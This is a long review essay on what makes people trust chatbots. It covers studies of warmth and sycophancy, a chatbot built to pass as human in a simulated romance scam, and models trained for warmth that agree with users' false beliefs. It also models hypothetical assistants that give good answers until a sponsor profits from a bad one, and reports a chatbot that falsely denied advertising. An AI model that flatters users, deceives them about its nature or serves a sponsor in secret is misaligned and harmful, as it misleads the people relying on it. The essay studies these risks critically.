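Finding a claim credible is different from acting on it. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) recorded which answers 199 people chose to six multiple-choice questions. Participants were given a chatbot that was wrong about three of the questions, and they could also search the web or consult other chatbots. One question was which animals, apart from primates, were the first to show that they recognised themselves in a mirror. The right answer was bottlenose dolphins, but the chatbot's answer was Asian elephants.

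Half of the conditions used a neutral chatbot, and half used a warm one that gave the same answers in friendlier language, with emojis and the opening "Amazing question!" When the chatbot's answer was wrong, people with the warm chatbot had about twice the odds of choosing that answer, though the true effect could plausibly range from a slight increase to nearly four times the odds.

Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth leads to over-reliance. But warmth may simply make people agree more often, whether the chatbot is right or wrong. It increased agreement with right answers by almost as much as with wrong ones, although the increase for right answers could be due to chance. When the researchers analysed right and wrong answers together, the effect was smaller and could also be due to chance. People with the warm chatbot did not clearly get fewer questions right. Someone who rejected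 the chatbot's wrong answer could still pick another wrong one.

The comparison may understate the effect of warmth, because participants rated even the neutral chatbot 4.8 out of 7 for warmth, compared with 5.7 for the warm one. People seem to find modern chatbots fairly friendly by default.

Warmth had no clear effect on whether people consulted other sources. That depended mainly on the person. 82 participants visited ordinary websites for every question, while 63 never visited any. Warmth therefore seems to affect how people judge an answer more than whether they check it.

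### A simulated romance scam

All these people had brief exchanges with what they knew was a program. Fraudsters who pose as friends or lovers have weeks to gain a victim's trust, and their victims aren't wary of a machine because they think they are writing to a person. In a romance-baiting scam, the fraudster builds an emotional bond by text message and then persuades the victim to put money into a fake investment.

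In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) simulated the stage at which a fraudster builds trust. They told volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online and asked them to chat with each of two partners on WhatsApp for at least 15 minutes a day for seven days. One partner was a member of university staff with six hours of training. The other was a chatbot that the researchers had set up to pass as human, running mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025. The conversations were friendly but not romantic, and the researchers revealed the deception afterwards.

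Of the 32 people who began the main study, 22 finished it. They trusted the chatbot more than the human partner. The table gives each measure's p-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the one observed if people trusted both partners equally. A small p-value means that chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap.

| What the questionnaire measured | Which partner scored higher | p-value |
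|---|---|---|
| Emotional trust | Chatbot | 0.004 |
| Feeling of connection | Chatbot | 0.020 |
| Reliability | Chatbot | 0.076 |
| Trust in online contacts | Chatbot | 0.085 |
| Overall trust | Chatbot | 0.007 |

The chatbot's advantage was clearest for emotional trust and connection. One participant called it "a very good listener", and another described its company as "almost addictive". Participants sent it 70 to 80 per cent of their messages.

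On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. About ten people (46 per cent) did so for the chatbot and about four (18 per cent) for the human. With such small numbers, the gap could be due to chance, depending on how many people installed both apps. The chatbot also recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, each with a different pretext, and some participants may just have had more use for the productivity app.

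The human partners were a weak standard of comparison. They were chatting as part of their regular jobs, and Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that professional scammers would have months of practice and a more desperate motive. The chatbot may have succeeded more because it was attentive than because it was especially skilled at manipulation. Attentiveness alone is still a risk, because a criminal who replaced human workers with a chatbot could easily offer it to every victim at once.

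Between late 2024 and 2025, Gressel and colleagues interviewed 34 insiders from scam operations about AI. All of them reported using ChatGPT daily, for tasks such as translating messages and drafting replies, but none described a fully automated scam. The researchers also ran romance-baiting conversations through three popular safety filters, which flagged none of them. Filters that look for harmful wording miss such conversations because kind and supportive messages are harmless in themselves.

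Nobody in the experiment risked any money, and agreeing to install an app is a much smaller commitment than handing over savings. The study is good evidence that a chatbot can win a stranger's emotional trust within a week, but it doesn't show how many people would then fall for the fraud.

### Whether flattery raises or lowers trust

The scam experiment did not separate kindness from agreement. Research that concentrates on agreement has produced apparently opposite results.

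Carro (2024), in *Flattering to Deceive*, found that sycophancy lowers trust. She asked 100 people three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. Participants first answered on their own, then had access to either ordinary ChatGPT or a version instructed to agree with them. They had to use the chatbot for the first question but could ignore it for the other two. Of the 50 participants with ordinary ChatGPT, 47 used it and followed its answers throughout, compared with 29 of the 50 with the sycophantic version.

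Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found the reverse in three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a real quarrel from their past with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. Those whose actions it endorsed rated the chatbot's integrity about 9 per cent higher and its competence about 8 per cent higher. They also rated its responses as better and were more willing to use it again.

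People whom the adviser endorsed became more convinced that they had been right in the quarrel and less willing to apologise or make amends. When participants wrote letters to the other person, 75 per cent of those from people the adviser had criticised contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50 per cent from people it had endorsed. The endorsed group had found the flattering adviser more trustworthy, even though it gave them a more one-sided view of their own conduct.

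An experiment by Sun and Wang helps to explain the conflict. They asked 224 people to discuss driverless cars with a chatbot that either adapted its opinion to match the user's or kept a balanced view, and that either spoke neutrally or gave frequent compliments. Agreement raised trust when the chatbot spoke neutrally but lowered it when the chatbot was complimentary, because people found agreement combined with praise less authentic.

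| | Carro | Cheng and colleagues, live chat | Sun and Wang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Factual questions | A real quarrel | Opinions on driverless cars |
| How obvious the sycophancy was | Highly exaggerated | Similar to that of commercial chatbots | With or without compliments |
| Compared with | Ordinary ChatGPT | A chatbot that criticised the user | A chatbot with a balanced view |
| Measure | Use of the chatbot, and a questionnaire | Questionnaires | Questionnaires |
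| Effect of agreement on trust | Lower | Higher | Higher in a neutral tone, lower with compliments |

The best-supported explanation is that agreement seems to raise trust when people take it for an honest opinion and lower it when they recognise it as flattery. Carro says that her chatbot's agreement was highly exaggerated, and many of her participants recognised its behaviour as abnormal. Cheng and colleagues' participants, by contrast, often described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

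In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, 804 people read an imaginary dispute and a chatbot's verdict on it, written in either a warm or a machine-like style. The estimates suggest that endorsement raised people's belief in the chatbot's integrity when the style was machine-like, but hardly at all when it was warm. This matches Sun and Wang's result, though the estimates are too imprecise to be conclusive on their own. Fan and colleagues likewise found that, in written explanations, a neutral tone earned more trust than flattery.

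*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a questionnaire study that separates the parts of sycophancy further, reports that people trusted a chatbot less when they found it more obsequious (correlations of −0.26 and −0.34) and trusted it more when it seemed more excited (0.24 and 0.25). Their ratings of its "uncritical agreement" had almost no relation to trust. Agreement may still win trust, since someone who believes that a chatbot agrees with her because she is right won't describe its agreement as uncritical.

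Whether people trust a chatbot that agrees with them probably also depends on the subject. A person who wants to know when Napoleon died needs correction if his guess is wrong, so a chatbot that repeats the guess is useless to him. Someone describing a quarrel usually wants to be in the right, and there is no established answer to check the chatbot's response against. None of these experiments gave the same flattering chatbot to people with factual questions and people with personal ones, so nobody knows how much of the conflict between their results comes from the subject.

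The results also differed more because the studies compared the flatterer with different chatbots. Carro used a normal, helpful assistant, while Cheng and colleagues used a critical one. According to an earlier version of their paper (2025), the critical chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the difference in trust may have come from users resenting the critical chatbot rather than trusting the sycophantic one more. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral chatbot, partly because people tended to interpret neutral replies as approval.

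Carro's findings have limits too. She excluded 70 people's work, in some cases because the sycophantic chatbot had given accurate answers instead of agreeing, so the groups she compared may have differed in other ways. Half of the participants learned the right answer after each question, and among users of the sycophantic chatbot, self-reported trust clearly fell only in that half.

Some of Carro's participants relied on the chatbot even though they distrusted it. Sixteen of the people who had not learned the answers followed the sycophantic version throughout, and 15 of those 16 said that its responses were neither reliable nor accurate. They rarely had to change an answer to follow it, since it usually endorsed the one they had already given.

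Some ordinary users notice flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions about ChatGPT, and in about 1.3 per cent of them people said sycophancy had damaged their trust. ChatGPT's flattery had left one user "deeply convinced" that a project would succeed. Others, including one who worked in mental health, defended the chatbot's supportive manner. The discussions cannot show how many people never noticed the flattery.

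An assistant can also agree with users without praising them. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) measures sycophancy mainly by whether a chatbot gives more considerations for the user's initial leaning than against it. For example, if a man is inclined to leave his job, an assistant might list five good reasons to resign and one to stay. Every reason may be true and the list looks like careful advice, so a user who has learned to distrust compliments would see no warning sign.

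### Whether training for warmth makes a model less accurate

A friendly tone does more harm if friendly models are also less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether warmth affects accuracy in five language models, including GPT-4o. They trained the models on real chatbot conversations in which the chatbots' replies had been rewritten in a warmer style with the same content. They then asked the original and warm versions the same questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

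The warm versions gave wrong answers more often, by an average of 7.4 percentage points, with increases of 8.6 points for medical questions and 4.9 for trivia. The paper's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, which must come from particular models or kinds of question, since the average is lower.

Warmth did more harm when the user seemed to need kindness. When users said they were sad, the gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. The gap was 11 points when users stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France. In one example, a user who felt down suggested that the Earth was flat, and the warm model sympathized and agreed.

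Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the models learn this from human writing. People often soften hard truths or avoid contradiction to protect a relationship, so warm language and inaccurate reassurance tend to appear together in training text. A model that learns to imitate the warmth may also learn to give inaccurate reassurance.

Any further training can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on cold, direct versions of the same conversations. Those models did about as well as the originals or better, making between 3 points more errors and 13 points fewer. Shorter replies did not explain the result either. The warm models mostly scored as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer relying on them could miss the problem.

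Instructions can have a similar effect. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), an earlier version of the study, reports that telling two models to be warm also increased their errors, though less consistently than training did. When users stated false beliefs, the increase reached 14 points for one model and 12 for the other. An operator trying to make a chatbot pleasant could therefore accidentally make it less accurate.

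These experiments involved no human users, so they measured the quality of the answers but not how many people believed them. The models are also from 2024, and the results do not show that warmth must reduce accuracy. A developer could train a model to be kind and to correct people, then test it with sad or mistaken users. Yazan and colleagues changed only the tone of the answers, while Ibrahim and colleagues let the content vary as well. Together, their results suggest that a warm chatbot may make more errors and that people may accept those errors more readily, but neither study measured the combined harm.

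### When people know their partner is an AI

People do not extend social trust to every AI. *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (Petrova, 2026) describes research by Fabian Dvorak and colleagues in which more than 3,000 people played five games for real money. In one, the trust game, a player sends money to another, the amount is multiplied, and the second player decides how much to return. In some matches, ChatGPT made the decisions for one of the two players.

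People who knew that ChatGPT was deciding cooperated less in all five games. They expected it to be selfish and acted defensively, and both players usually earned less as a result. In four of the games, the distrust that caused these losses was misplaced, because ChatGPT tended to make generous and cooperative choices. In the fifth, both players had to pick the same item from a list without communicating, and ChatGPT seldom chose the popular one.

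This does not contradict the experiments on conversational style. A partner in a game can gain at the player's expense, whereas people consult an adviser because they want help. ChatGPT also made its choices without chatting to the other player, so a friendly manner could not make people less wary. Dvorak and colleagues tried to match its decisions to the personality of the player it represented, but this did not restore cooperation.

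Knowing that an adviser is an AI seems to offer less protection. In another of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, 801 people read the same responses to a dispute, but some thought a person had written them and others thought an AI had. Those who thought it was an AI trusted it less and rated its advice lower, yet its flattery influenced their view of the dispute just as much. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a similar limit for labels that warn about sycophancy. In Jones and colleagues' quiz, students even followed AI advisers more often than human ones.

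Players in the games cooperated less when they knew they faced an AI, which also gives people a reason to hide their use of it. When players were unsure whether they faced a person or a program, they cooperated as they would with a person. Players who could hand their decisions to ChatGPT did so about 40 per cent of the time, and were especially likely to when the other player would not find out.

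## How a good record reduces checking

A long run of good answers is much better evidence that a chatbot deserves trust than a friendly manner, which means little, and it is sensible for users to rely on that record. But a good record also gives users a reason to stop checking, and an unchecked system can start to give bad answers without anyone noticing.

### When checking stops being worthwhile

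Checking takes time, so it makes sense only when it is likely to save more than it costs. A user should check an answer when

*p* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the answer is bad, *L* is the loss from acting on a bad answer, and *c* is the cost of checking. This assumes that a check always catches a bad answer.

Suppose Maya asks an assistant to write spreadsheet formulas. She can test a formula in 2 minutes, and using a bad one leads to 60 minutes of repairs. Testing saves her time on average when the chance of a bad formula is above 2 in 60, or 1 in 30.

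Maya doesn't know the true chance of a bad answer, so she estimates it from the assistant's record. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard method, puts it at 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* good answers and no bad ones. The estimate starts at one half, when she knows nothing about the assistant, and falls with every good answer.

| Good answers so far | Estimated chance that the next is bad | Expected loss without a check | Cost of a check |
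|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 2 | 30 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 8 | 1 in 10 | 6 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 18 | 1 in 20 | 3 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 28 | 1 in 30 | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 58 | 1 in 60 | 1 minute | 2 minutes |

After 28 good answers, the expected time lost by skipping a check is no greater than the time the check takes, so checking no longer saves time on average. In general, this happens when the number of good answers, *n*, reaches *L*/*c* − 2, where *L* is the time lost to a bad formula and *c* is the time a check takes. If a bad formula wasted 600 minutes, Maya should keep checking until the 298th good answer. If a better interface cut the time for a check to 30 seconds, she should continue until the 118th. If her checks caught only half of the bad formulas, however, they would stop saving time after 13 good answers.

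Once Maya stops checking the formulas, she also stops learning how reliable they are. If she counts the next 100 unchecked formulas as good, her estimate will fall to 1 in 130. An error message will alert her to a faulty formula, but she may not notice one that slightly understates a cost.

Some researchers define trust as reduced checking. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025) treats it as a mental shortcut that spares people from constantly monitoring a partner. This definition is narrower than a willingness to rely on a system, since someone may skip a check only because he is in a hurry, but researchers can observe whether people check. People do seem to check less when they trust more. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), people who checked a chatbot's citations tended to rate its answers as less trustworthy. They may have checked because they already had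 doubts, or begun to doubt the answers because of what they found.

### When past answers do not predict the next one

The estimate 1/(*n* + 2) assumes that every answer has the same chance of being bad. That is reasonable for honest errors on similar tasks, but not for an assistant that behaves differently when its operator has something to gain.

In a hypothetical group of 100 assistants, 80 always give good answers, 15 are careless and get half their answers wrong, and five give good answers except when a sponsor would profit from a bad one. Maya picks an assistant at random and gets 28 good formulas. A careless assistant would manage this about once in 268 million attempts, so she can rule out those 15. She can't rule out the five deceptive assistants, because no sponsor would profit from giving her a bad formula. The chance that she has one of them has risen slightly, from 5 per cent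 to 5.9 per cent (5 in 85).

The record is excellent evidence that the assistant is competent, but it reveals almost nothing about whose interests the assistant serves. If Maya now asks which accounting software to buy, and a sponsor sells such software, the chance of a bad answer is 5.9 per cent. Even if a bad choice wastes only 60 minutes, the expected loss is 3.5 minutes, so a two-minute check is worthwhile. If she relied on the estimate based on her formulas, she would skip the check.

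A user who reconsiders how much to check whenever the stakes rise has some protection. With a 1 in 30 chance of a bad answer, a possible loss of 600 minutes justifies up to 20 minutes of checking, however good the record is. But this depends on noticing that the stakes have changed, and a user who has got into the habit of not checking may not notice. The incentives can also change while the stakes stay the same, for example if the operator signs a new sponsor or an attacker alters the model. The good record then only shows how the system behaved before the change.

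Even an accurate average can mislead. Suppose an assistant gives one bad answer in 30, always on the question that earns its operator a commission. Maya's estimate of 1 in 30 is right on average but wrong for every question, because the chance of a bad answer is zero for 29 of them and 100% for the other. If she could tell which question earned the commission, she would need to check only that answer.

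Random checks are a partial solution. If Maya tests a quarter of the answers, chosen at random, she spends an average of 30 seconds per answer. If the assistant starts giving only bad answers, the chance that she misses the first ten is under 6 per cent. But she has a 75 per cent chance of missing a single bad answer, so random checks work better against a lasting change, such as an attack, than against one well-timed betrayal.

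### A game between users and developers

Whether users check also affects what is profitable for developers. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) studies this with an evolutionary game, a mathematical model in which people tend to copy whoever is doing better, so profitable strategies spread.

In the model, users and developers play a game over repeated rounds. A developer supplies either a safe system or an unsafe one. Each user follows one of five strategies, which differ in when the user adopts the system and how often the user checks it. The table shows each strategy's average payoff per round, calculated from the model's formulas with the values used in the researchers' simulations: ten rounds, a benefit of 4 from a safe system, a loss of 0.8 from an unsafe one and a loss of 0.5 for each check.

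| User's strategy | Safe system | Unsafe system |
|---|---|---|
| Always use it and never check | 4.00 | −0.80 |
| Never use it | 0 | 0 |
| Check every round, and use it only if it was safe last time | 3.50 | −0.58 |
| The same, but after three safe rounds in a row, keep using it and check a quarter of the time | 3.76 | −0.58 |
| The same, but after three unsafe rounds in a row, refuse it and check a quarter of the time | 3.50 | −0.32 |

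The developer earns 4 each round that someone uses its system. Making the system safe costs 0.5 per round, and supplying an unsafe one brings a penalty, set at 0.1 in many of the simulations. With that penalty, an unsafe system earns the developer 3.9 per round from a user who never checks, compared with 3.5 for a safe one. A user who checks abandons an unsafe system after the first round, which cuts the developer's average to 0.39 per round.

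On these figures, a fairly small group of vigilant users can protect everyone. If nobody refuses the system outright, safety is more profitable as long as about 12 per cent of users check. But each vigilant user would do better to leave the checking to others, since users who never check earn 4.00 from a safe system and those who check occasionally earn 3.76. If too many people stop checking, unsafe systems become profitable again.

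Bashir and colleagues found three simple outcomes that can last.

| Long-run outcome | When it is stable |
|---|---|
| Developers supply unsafe systems and nobody uses them | Unsafe systems do users more harm than good |
| Developers supply unsafe systems and everybody uses them | Unsafe systems still do users some good, and the penalty is smaller than the cost of safety |
| Developers supply safe systems and everybody uses them | The penalty is larger than the cost of safety |

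The first and third outcomes can both be stable under the same conditions, so a market may settle into either, depending on where it starts.

The researchers then varied the cost of checking, keeping the penalty at 0.1, well below the cost of safety. When checks cost little, developers soon supplied only safe systems. When a check cost 0.5, the market cycled: users relaxed, developers exploited them, and users became vigilant again. When a check cost 1, a quarter of the benefit of a safe system, users stopped checking, developers switched to unsafe systems, and users then abandoned them.

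In another version, simulated users and developers learned by trial and error instead of copying each other. Safe development survived higher checking costs because some users still checked occasionally. It collapsed when a check cost 2. With faster learning, it collapsed at a cost of 1.5 because users gave up checking sooner.

Bashir and colleagues conclude that safe, widely used systems require both cheap checks and meaningful penalties. In their model, cheap checks keep enough users vigilant to make unsafe systems unprofitable, while penalties reduce the profit from exploiting users who don't check. Cheap checks alone may not be a lasting solution, because in the model an outcome where every developer is safe is never stable while the penalty is smaller than the cost of safety.

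The researchers also say that regulation alone is not enough, but their model supports this claim less. In its one good stable outcome, no user checks, and the penalty alone keeps developers honest. This works because the model applies the penalty every time someone uses an unsafe system. If a regulator caught only one case in ten, the penalty would have to exceed 5 instead of 0.5 for the same effect. Users' checks might then help the regulator find the cases it missed, but the model does not include this.

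The most important limitation for studying deception is that each developer is either safe or unsafe throughout, so none behaves well until users stop checking and then takes advantage of them. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* included a strategy that builds trust in order to exploit it, and trusting strategies still succeeded against it. But that model assumed that lost trust can never be regained, which increases what a betrayer loses. A company that can win its customers back, or find new ones, loses less by betraying them.

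Both models also leave out much of what makes checking difficult in practice. *Trust or Check?* assumes that a check always shows whether a system is safe and that all users find checking equally easy. The researchers also acknowledge that incidents may be only partly visible. The model helps show how checks and penalties interact, but its numbers are not estimates for any real market.

### How people respond to good and bad records

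Unlike Maya, who starts out doubtful and becomes more trusting as the good answers accumulate, real people seem to start out trusting. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, people learned the right answer after each question. On the first question, before the AI had any record, it persuaded 83 per cent of those who disagreed with it. After four good answers it persuaded 90 per cent, an increase that could be due to chance.

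That comparison may hide some of the effect, because the AI argued for the truth more often on the first question than on the last. With a fairer starting point, persuasion rose from 74 to 90 per cent, though a different analysis gave weaker evidence of a rise. A poor record had a larger effect. An AI that had been right only half the time persuaded 55 per cent of people on the last question. Jones and colleagues conclude that people mostly begin with trust and lose it when they learn of errors.

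A good record helped human advisers much less than AI advisers. The human advisers persuaded 51 per cent of people after four good answers and 45 per cent after a mixed record. This may be because people expect a program to behave more consistently than a person. Jones and colleagues also suggest that the human advisers, who often knew little about the subject, explained even right answers badly and so got less credit for them.

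A good record also made falsehoods more persuasive. When the adviser in the first experiment argued for a wrong answer on the last question, it persuaded 96 per cent of the 24 students it had always advised correctly, but only 71 per cent of the 21 it had advised correctly half the time. These groups are small, but the result fits the third experiment, in which a perfect record helped the adviser talk most students out of an answer they were sure of. Pilot sessions for *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, a study of security chatbots, also suggested that good advice may build trust, but one participant stopped trusting the chatbot altogether after that trust was "shattered".

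Trust may depend on the order of good and bad answers as well as their number. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) asked 364 people to imagine being either military operators or moderators protecting children on social media. Each person saw 14 images that an AI had classified, said whether they agreed, and then saw the correct classification. Most people saw the AI make one error, flagging something harmless as dangerous. The error was either severe or minor, and came first, last or at a random point. The table shows how much people trusted the AI afterwards, on a scale from 1 to 5.

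| When the error came | Severe error | Minor error |
|---|---|---|
| First image | 2.98 | 3.24 |
| Random point | 3.05 | 3.27 |
| Last image | 2.72 | 3.30 |
| No error | 3.40 | 3.26 |

Trust was lowest after a severe error on the last image. One participant said, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." Minor errors made almost no difference to trust, whenever they occurred. The effect of a late, severe error was clear only in the military scenario.

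Freel and colleagues conclude that late errors damage trust more because people give more weight to recent events. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that severity matters. Trust was only 0.26 points lower among people who saw a severe error last than among those who saw it first, and the researchers do not list this difference as statistically significant. The two groups in the bottom row saw no errors, and their averages differ by 0.14 points, so a gap of 0.26 is not much larger than the ordinary variation between groups.

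If users do give recent answers more weight, that can be reasonable, because a system may have changed, and its latest answers would then be the best guide to what it will do next. Someone who only counts errors would ignore the order. After one error in 14 answers, they would put the chance of another at (1 + 1)/(14 + 2), or 1 in 8, whether the error came first or last. Giving recent answers more weight becomes dangerous when an operator can choose the order. Freel and colleagues warn that a system could give its weaker answers early and finish with strong ones, leaving users with a good impression. They did not test this, but some participants did forgive an early error, including one who said the AI "went from bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool".

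These participants always learned when the AI was wrong, while a deceptive assistant would not correct its own bad answers. Without that feedback, the students in Jones and colleagues' second experiment showed no sign of adjusting their reliance from one conversation to the next. Freel and colleagues also measured trust only by questionnaire, but *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that people followed wrong recommendations more often when they had just reported high trust, with correlations between 0.50 and 0.78. The researchers calculated these correlations from averages for each level of trust, which hides much of the variation between individuals.

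### Why users' own tests miss subtle faults

Users can test a chatbot by trying to make it misbehave, instead of waiting for a record to build up. In *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness* (2026), Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues asked 254 people in the United States to do this. The participants held 551 conversations and flagged any response they found problematic, questionable or unfair. They mostly tested subjects related to their everyday use, and often didn't find the problems they expected.

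Afterwards, participants on the whole considered the chatbot more trustworthy. The University of Maryland's *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction*, an article about the study, explains that many of them treated the session as a personal audit and took the lack of obvious faults as a sign of reliability. But this can't be the whole explanation, because trust also rose among those who had found a problem. Tolsdorf and colleagues suggest that people judged the chatbot by its performance and usefulness, and assumed that it had reasoned its way to its answers. A useful conversation may therefore have raised trust even when the test went badly.

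Higher trust may have been reasonable, because a chatbot that does well in a fair test deserves some credit. But two conversations are a small test. If a fault appears in one conversation out of 100, a person who holds two has a 98 per cent chance of missing it. Even 28 good answers in a row are weaker evidence than they seem, because a system that is wrong one time in ten would produce such a run about 5 per cent of the time. People who trusted the chatbot more at the start were less likely to flag problems, so the users with the most misplaced trust may be the least likely to discover the problem by testing.

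Users also tend to test for the wrong faults. According to the University of Maryland's article, they look for obvious problems, such as political favouritism or instructions for illegal acts, and overlook implicit bias and social manipulation. Users can spot an obvious fault, such as instructions for building a bomb, in a single answer. But developers also know about these faults and work to prevent them, so a chatbot's refusal to explain bomb-making is very weak evidence that it doesn't favour a sponsor.

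People can often detect subtle faults only by comparing many answers. Suppose a chatbot advises people on what salary to ask for, and its suggestions average £50,000 for men and £48,000 for women with the same experience. If individual suggestions typically vary by about £4,000 either way, £48,000 looks reasonable to the woman who receives it. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, a tester would need more than 60 answers for men and as many for women, with the requests otherwise identical. Few people would run this test before asking for advice.

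Favouritism towards a sponsor is even harder to detect, because it appears only on certain subjects. A user would have to ask about the sponsor's products and compare the answers with an independent source, but most users don't know who the sponsors are. They can't rely on asking the chatbot either, because it may falsely deny being paid to advertise, as one participant's chatbot did.

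## Choosing and testing protections in the interface

Since users can rarely expose subtle favouritism by testing a chatbot, designers have tried to build protection into the interface. They can add a warning, show how certain the system is, ask users to think first, make answers easier to check or explain the system's objective. Any of these may stop users from following bad advice, but may also put them off good advice or waste their time. A useful protection therefore has to reduce reliance on bad systems much more than on good ones.

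### How cues reach the user

In 2022, Liao and Sundar proposed MATCH, a model of how an AI system's real qualities shape users' trust. These qualities are the underlying AI model's ability, the benevolence of the intentions behind it and the integrity of the process by which it reaches its answers. Users can't see these qualities directly, but the interface provides trustworthiness cues through the answers themselves, information about the system and ways of interacting with it.

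Users can examine a cue carefully, or they can apply a heuristic, a rule of thumb such as "if doctors approve of it, it must be sound". People tend to use heuristics when they lack the time, knowledge or motivation to examine the cue carefully. Heuristics are often sensible, because many of them are right most of the time.

The same cue can help one user and mislead another. Liao and Sundar imagine an app called HealthChecker that suggests diagnoses to a patient, Eric, and sends them to his doctor, Jessie. When the app lists the symptoms behind a diagnosis, Jessie can compare the list with what she knows about the disease. Eric lacks that knowledge and may assume the app is competent just because it gives an explanation. Doctors' ratings of the app's diagnoses would help him more, since a high rating is a good reason to trust a diagnosis.

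According to Liao and Sundar, a good cue meets three conditions. The developer uses it truthfully, it reflects a quality that makes the system trustworthy, and it leads users to trust better systems more. HealthChecker's sleek design fails the second condition because it has nothing to do with the quality of the diagnoses. The list of symptoms may fail the third for Eric, even if the list is accurate. HealthChecker is a hypothetical example, so it illustrates the model but does not test it.

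### When a cue is worth believing

A dishonest developer will ignore the requirement that cues be truthful. Liao and Sundar therefore borrow an idea from evolutionary biology, where a signal is reliable if animals without the quality it indicates don't have the resources to produce it. They recommend that the AI industry favour cues that are expensive for developers.

Expense alone isn't enough, however. An elaborate diagram of the system's reasoning costs an honest and a dishonest developer about the same, and the dishonest one may have more to gain from it. A cue separates good systems from bad ones when

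*C*(bad) > *G*(bad) and *C*(good) < *G*(good)

where *C* is the expected cost of displaying the cue, including any penalty for faking it, and *G* is the expected gain from the trust it brings.

Suppose winning users' trust is worth £100,000 to any developer. A developer can seek that trust by claiming on its website that its system is 95 per cent accurate. An honest developer spends £5,000 measuring the accuracy first, while a dishonest one makes up the number and spends £100 on the web page. Alternatively, a developer can pay an outside tester £20,000 to set questions that the developer has never seen. A good system has a 95 per cent chance of passing this test, and a bad one a 5 per cent chance.

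| Expected gain after costs | Good system | Bad system |
|---|---|---|
| Self-declared accuracy | £95,000 | £99,900 |
| Outside test | £75,000 | −£15,000 |

The developers of a good system and a bad one will both declare a high accuracy, so users learn nothing from the declaration. Only the developer of the good system will pay to have it tested, so a pass is strong evidence that the system is good.

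The result depends on the numbers chosen. If trust were worth £1 million, a 5 per cent chance of passing would be worth £50,000, so the developer of the bad system would pay for the test too. A pass would still be informative, because among 90 good systems and ten bad ones, about 86 good systems and an average of 0.5 bad ones would pass. But if developers could retake the test and hide their failures, a bad system would pass after about 20 attempts on average. Those attempts would cost £400,000, well below the £1 million that trust is worth, so the tester would have to limit retakes or publish every result.

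A missing test result is weaker evidence, because the test would not be worth its fee to a small honest developer who stood to gain only £15,000 from users' trust. Liao and Sundar acknowledge that expensive cues could put smaller companies at a disadvantage.

The test must also measure the right quality. A shopping assistant that favours a sponsor could pass an accuracy test as easily as an honest one, so passing would be evidence that an assistant is competent but not that it serves the user's interests.

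Citations are easy for an AI model to produce, and a long list of them can earn unwarranted trust even when no dishonesty is involved. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) examined the web links that AI models gave as sources, and found that models that gave more links did not give more reliable ones. GPT-5.1 gave an average of 46.4 links per question, of which 8.5 per cent did not work, or about four dead links per question. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an average of 10.7, of which 4.2 per cent did not work, or about one dead link every two questions.

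### Warnings

There is little evidence that a general warning that an AI can make mistakes works. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on whether people notice and act on AI errors, found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment, the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a particular AI tended to fail worked better. Across three kinds of task, they helped people find errors and rely on the AI more appropriately.

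*PaperTrail* (2026) cites a controlled experiment in which simple disclaimers that stayed on the screen were effective. But *The Transparency Trap* (2026) points out that the same standard disclaimers appear with many kinds of answer, so people may learn to ignore them over time.

A warning can also change what people think of a system without changing its influence on them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, 2,610 people talked to a chatbot about a real quarrel, and it took their side. A banner saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong lowered their trust slightly, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. It did not reliably make them less sure that they had been right or more willing to make amends. The researchers warn that such labels may offer "a false sense of protection".

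Warnings may work better when they appear just as the system tries to steer the user. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) tested a cartoon dog that sat beside a chat window and barked when a separate AI model detected manipulation. In the study, 150 people used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a presentation. At ten set points, the chatbot tried to flatter them, favour a brand, claim human experiences, slip in an unrequested topic or encourage something harmful. The table shows how often people then accepted its suggestion.

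| Protection | Suggestions accepted |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing on manipulation beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing an example of manipulation | 59.3% |
| Warning during the chat, which users could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warning during the chat, with a compulsory written reply | 63.0% |

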